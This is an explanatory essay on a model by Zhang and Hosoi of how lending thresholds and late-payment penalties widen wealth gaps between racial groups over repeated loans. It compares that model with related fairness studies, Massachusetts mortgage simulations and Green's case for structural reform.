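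Another proposition shows that the same threshold gives both groups their highest possible average. Except at the limits, this threshold is the break-even point, so a higher one would turn away people whom a loan would help, and a lower one would approve people whom a loan would hurt. Even separate thresholds for the two groups could therefore narrow the gap only by leaving at least one group worse off than it could have been.

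Thresholds still affect borrowers near them. The model leaves out the lender's profit, but a profit-seeking lender might set its threshold at 0.8. The borrower at 0.7 would then gain nothing, and the gap would grow to 0.27. Lowering the threshold to 2/3 would give that borrower a small expected gain and reduce the gap to 0.26.

### What happens after many payments

Without outside intervention, everyone eventually ends up either at *p* = 1 or permanently below the threshold. Zhang and Hosoi prove this by treating each borrower's path as a random walk. When *c* and *k* are ratios of whole numbers, *p* can take only finitely many values. From any value above the threshold, a long enough run of late payments leads to rejection, which is permanent in the model.

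The size of the penalty therefore matters more than it appears to after one round. The next table shows what happens to the same two borrowers until each reaches one of these end points, calculated from the model's rules with *k* = 0.1.

| Threshold | *c* | Average end point from 0.9 | Average end point from 0.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
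| 2/3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Lowering the threshold alone raises the weaker borrower's chance of reaching the maximum of 1 from 53% to 65%, because one late payment no longer ends the process. But borrowers who still fail fall further before the lender cuts them off, so the average hardly changes. Halving the penalty and lowering the threshold together cut the gap by almost two thirds. The gap can close in the long run because the stronger borrower stops pulling ahead at the maximum.

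### Equality, efficiency and the mortgage data

To compare policies, Zhang and Hosoi give a policymaker a fixed capacity to change the penalty *c*. The policymaker can reduce *c* for everyone, reduce it twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone, or leave it unchanged and adjust only the thresholds. Each policy's score is −α times the gap between the groups plus (1 − α) times the total change in the two groups' averages, so a high α means a strong preference for equality.

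In simulations with invented populations, a low α of 0.2 tended to favor helping only the disadvantaged group, because that group often has more room to improve and targeted help can produce a larger total gain. A high α of 0.8, which puts more weight on the gap, tended to favor changing only the thresholds, because holding the advantaged group back can close the gap more easily. When both groups started out strong and close together, a large reduction in penalties did more good if it covered everyone.

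These recommendations should be treated with some caution because the printed formula uses the absolute size of each group's change, so a loss of 0.1 counts as much as a gain of 0.1. If the simulations used the formula as printed, harmful threshold changes scored higher than they should have.

Zhang and Hosoi then applied the model to Massachusetts mortgages. Federal records for 2021 include applicants' race but not whether they later paid on time, so the researchers trained a separate risk model on 8,867 Fannie Mae loans from 2017 and used it to predict each 2021 applicant's risk of a late payment. Because the two sources shared few variables, the risk model used only loan size, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio and number of housing units. A linear version with these variables explained about 2% of the variation in late payment, compared with 7% when it included credit scores.

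White applicants were ahead of Black applicants at every level of predicted repayment, as the propositions require. With *c* at 2 and the best threshold, the averages after 25 rounds were about 0.94 for white applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants. When *c* was below 1, both groups approached 1 and the choice of policy made little difference. When *c* was above 1 and the policymaker could reduce it a lot, the best policy in the simulation was to reduce it for everyone.

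The paper is less clear about which policy was best in the simulation when only a small reduction was possible and the policymaker preferred equality. It calls the best policy "beta-only", its name for changing thresholds alone, but describes that policy as lowering *c* for one group.

The researchers tried a range of values for *c* without estimating the real one, so the exercise shows how the model behaves with realistic starting gaps, not what Massachusetts should do. They point out that people who expect a rejection often don't apply, which probably makes the gap in the data smaller than the real one.

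### When fairness constraints help or harm

The model builds on *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which examines how borrowers' credit scores change after a bank adopts a fairness criterion. In the paper's simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. Because the penalty is twice the reward, borrowers break even at a repayment probability of 2/3, as they do when *c* is 2.

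The bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. A loan to someone with a chance between 67% and 80% would help the borrower on average but lose the bank money. If a fairness constraint makes the bank lend more to a disadvantaged group, the extra loans help when they go to people in this range but can do harm when they go to people below it.

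Liu and colleagues tested this with 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When the bank had to approve Black and white applicants at equal rates, it lent so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. Their average score did not fall when the bank instead had to approve an equal share of the people in each group who would repay. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither constraint lowered Black applicants' average score, because the bank started from a much stricter threshold.

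The constraints are also more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, since it would otherwise lend that group too little. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. This would work only if the bank could predict how loans affect people.

Small changes to such models can reverse their conclusions. Zhang and Hosoi cite a 2019 model by Joshua Williams and Zico Kolter with slightly different rules for how borrowers change. In that model, unconstrained lending could increase inequality, while fairness constraints could make the groups converge.

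A fairer policy might save the lender money later. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider an applicant on whom the lender expects to break even. If this person repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. Approving them can therefore increase the lender's profit in the next round, with little risk of reducing it.

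In simulations, they gave the lender increasing reasons to reduce the rejection rate of the group that it rejected most. The larger the reward for repayment, the further the lender could lower its threshold for Black applicants at no cost to either side in the next round:

| Points gained by repaying | Points lost by defaulting | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 150 | 655 | 620 |
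| 75 | 150 | 655 | 580 |
| 150 | 150 | 655 | 550 |

The comparison counts only the lender's costs after scores have changed, so it leaves out any losses on the extra loans, which the lender would have to absorb first. In a competitive market, some of the borrowers the lender had helped would also take their next loan elsewhere. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn about lenders that judge themselves by accuracy. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, approving more people made the lender's later decisions more accurate because more of the people it then rejected were bad risks.

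Another approach is to have the lender aim directly at the gap in wealth. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, simulated a lender that learned from experience while men and women became more or less likely to apply, depending on their group's wealth and past approvals. These are the results for the more successful of the two learning methods they compared in detail:

| The lender's aim | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
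|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Profit and equal approval of people who would repay | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 47 | 4.91 |

Equal approval rates did little to close the gap because men started out wealthier and applied more often. The other method usually ended up approving nearly everyone, and when it did, the gap exceeded 3,000. Although the lender controlled only approvals, these results don't contradict Zhang and Hosoi's, because the lender could see each applicant's sex and didn't have to use the same threshold for everyone. A US lender could not legally decide approvals this way.

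### The case for changing the structure

In Zhang and Hosoi's model, the lender predicts accurately, applies one rule to everyone and charges everyone the same penalty, yet the gap grows. Zhang and Hosoi connect this with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, which often arises without anyone doing anything blameworthy. Looking for a biased lender would then miss the problem. They recommend asking why a late payment leads to such large losses.

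The idea of a structural intervention comes from Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021). Green argues that the conflict between fairness criteria is so painful because oppression has left one group with more of the traits that count against people in a decision, and people are then punished for having those traits. Even if risk scores were perfectly accurate, a larger share of Black defendants would go to jail, because discrimination has created conditions that raise their risk of offending.

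Green draws on the legal scholar Martha Minow, who describes a dilemma in treating people who differ. Treating everyone alike preserves the effects of past inequality, but special treatment can stigmatize the people it is supposed to help. Green's way out is to reform what comes before and after the decision. In college admissions, this would mean funding schools more equally, so that fewer applicants arrive at a disadvantage, and creating more ways to live well without a degree, so that a rejection matters less. (Green calls only the second kind of reform "structural".)

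The strongest evidence for this approach concerns penalties that create the risk they are meant to control. Green cites research finding that jailing defendants before trial prevents some crime in the short term but makes them more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. Several US jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies without any observed increase in reoffending. The penalty *ck* works similarly, because each late payment makes the next one more likely.

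### Who controls the penalty

A lender controls part of the penalty for paying late, even though it didn't create the racial wealth gap and can't rebuild the housing market. It sets its own late fees and can offer forbearance, which lets a borrower pause or reduce payments during a crisis. Credit-scoring companies decide how many points a late payment takes off a borrower's score, and legislatures decide how easily a landlord can evict someone over one missed rent payment. Zhang and Hosoi consider eviction a better fit for their model than mortgages, where the penalties are already fairly mild.

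Zhang and Hosoi start from the view that data scientists and decision-makers are responsible for the social consequences of their systems. It seems more reasonable to hold each of them responsible for the parts they can change. A lender that could offer forbearance cheaply has a weak excuse for not doing so, but it can reasonably decline to offset a century of housing discrimination by itself. Governments have to do most of the rest, partly because a lender that bears the cost alone may lose business to lenders that don't.

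Reducing the penalty places a burden on others. Forbearance delays the lender's income, and a credit score that barely reacts to late payments gives other lenders less information. The model limits how far the policymaker can reduce *c*, but it does not represent who bears the burden.

It also assumes that people pay just as reliably when the penalty is smaller. This may not matter much for the borrower at 0.7, because cutting *c* from 2 to 1 raises the expected gain from 0.01 to 0.04, and the chance of paying on time would have to drop from 70% to 55% to cancel that improvement. But a drop of that size would cause severe losses for the lender, so the lender would need to test a new forbearance program on a small scale first.

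### Applicants who need an answer now

Better schools and cheaper housing will come too late for someone applying for a mortgage now. Reducing the late-payment penalty, *c*, doesn't help rejected applicants either, because only approved borrowers can pay late. If *c* falls from 2 to 1, the borrower's break-even point falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so more people would benefit from a loan. But the lender's break-even point stays the same unless someone else covers part of its losses, so it will keep rejecting the same applicants.

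Structural reform therefore can't replace a fair decision rule. In the meantime, a lender can still correct distorted records, look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, and tell applicants which changes would get them approved. Green's work and Zhang and Hosoi's both allow for this. Green's method returns to the usual fairness criteria when neither the disparity nor the decision's consequences reflect or worsen a social hierarchy. Zhang and Hosoi write that these criteria have a different function and should not be rejected entirely.

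### How much depends on the update rule

Zhang and Hosoi's central result depends on assuming that everyone gains the same amount from a timely payment. If each timely payment instead moved a borrower a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, people with more room to improve would gain more. With no penalty for late payment, the borrowers at 0.9 and 0.7 would move on average to 0.909 and 0.721, narrowing the gap from 0.20 to about 0.19. Under the original rule, it grew to 0.22. If a late payment set a borrower back by twice what a timely one would have gained, the gap would grow only to 0.204. Zhang and Hosoi acknowledge that wealth may affect repayment in such uneven ways.

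How a model treats rejected applicants also matters. In Zhang and Hosoi's model, a rejection does not change an applicant's standing, while Valdrighi and colleagues subtract 50 points in their main simulations. If a rejection lowered *p* by 0.02 in Zhang and Hosoi's model, for instance because the applicant turned to a more expensive lender, anyone with *p* above 0.60, instead of 0.67, would be better off with a loan than a rejection, which would strengthen the case for a lower threshold.

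Researchers also disagree about the penalty for default. Liu and colleagues set it at twice the gain from repayment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a ten-point credit score that rises one point after repayment and falls one point after default, which corresponds to a *c* of 1. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, a default does not reduce the borrower's wealth. None of these numbers comes from following real borrowers, although the right policy depends on them.

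A lender could estimate the penalty by offering forbearance by lottery to borrowers who had just missed a payment, then comparing how reliably those with and without forbearance paid over the next few years. If those with forbearance paid much more reliably, the penalty was causing many of the later missed payments. If both groups paid equally reliably, easing the penalty would do little to close the gap, and the money would be better spent on reducing the disadvantages people face before they apply.
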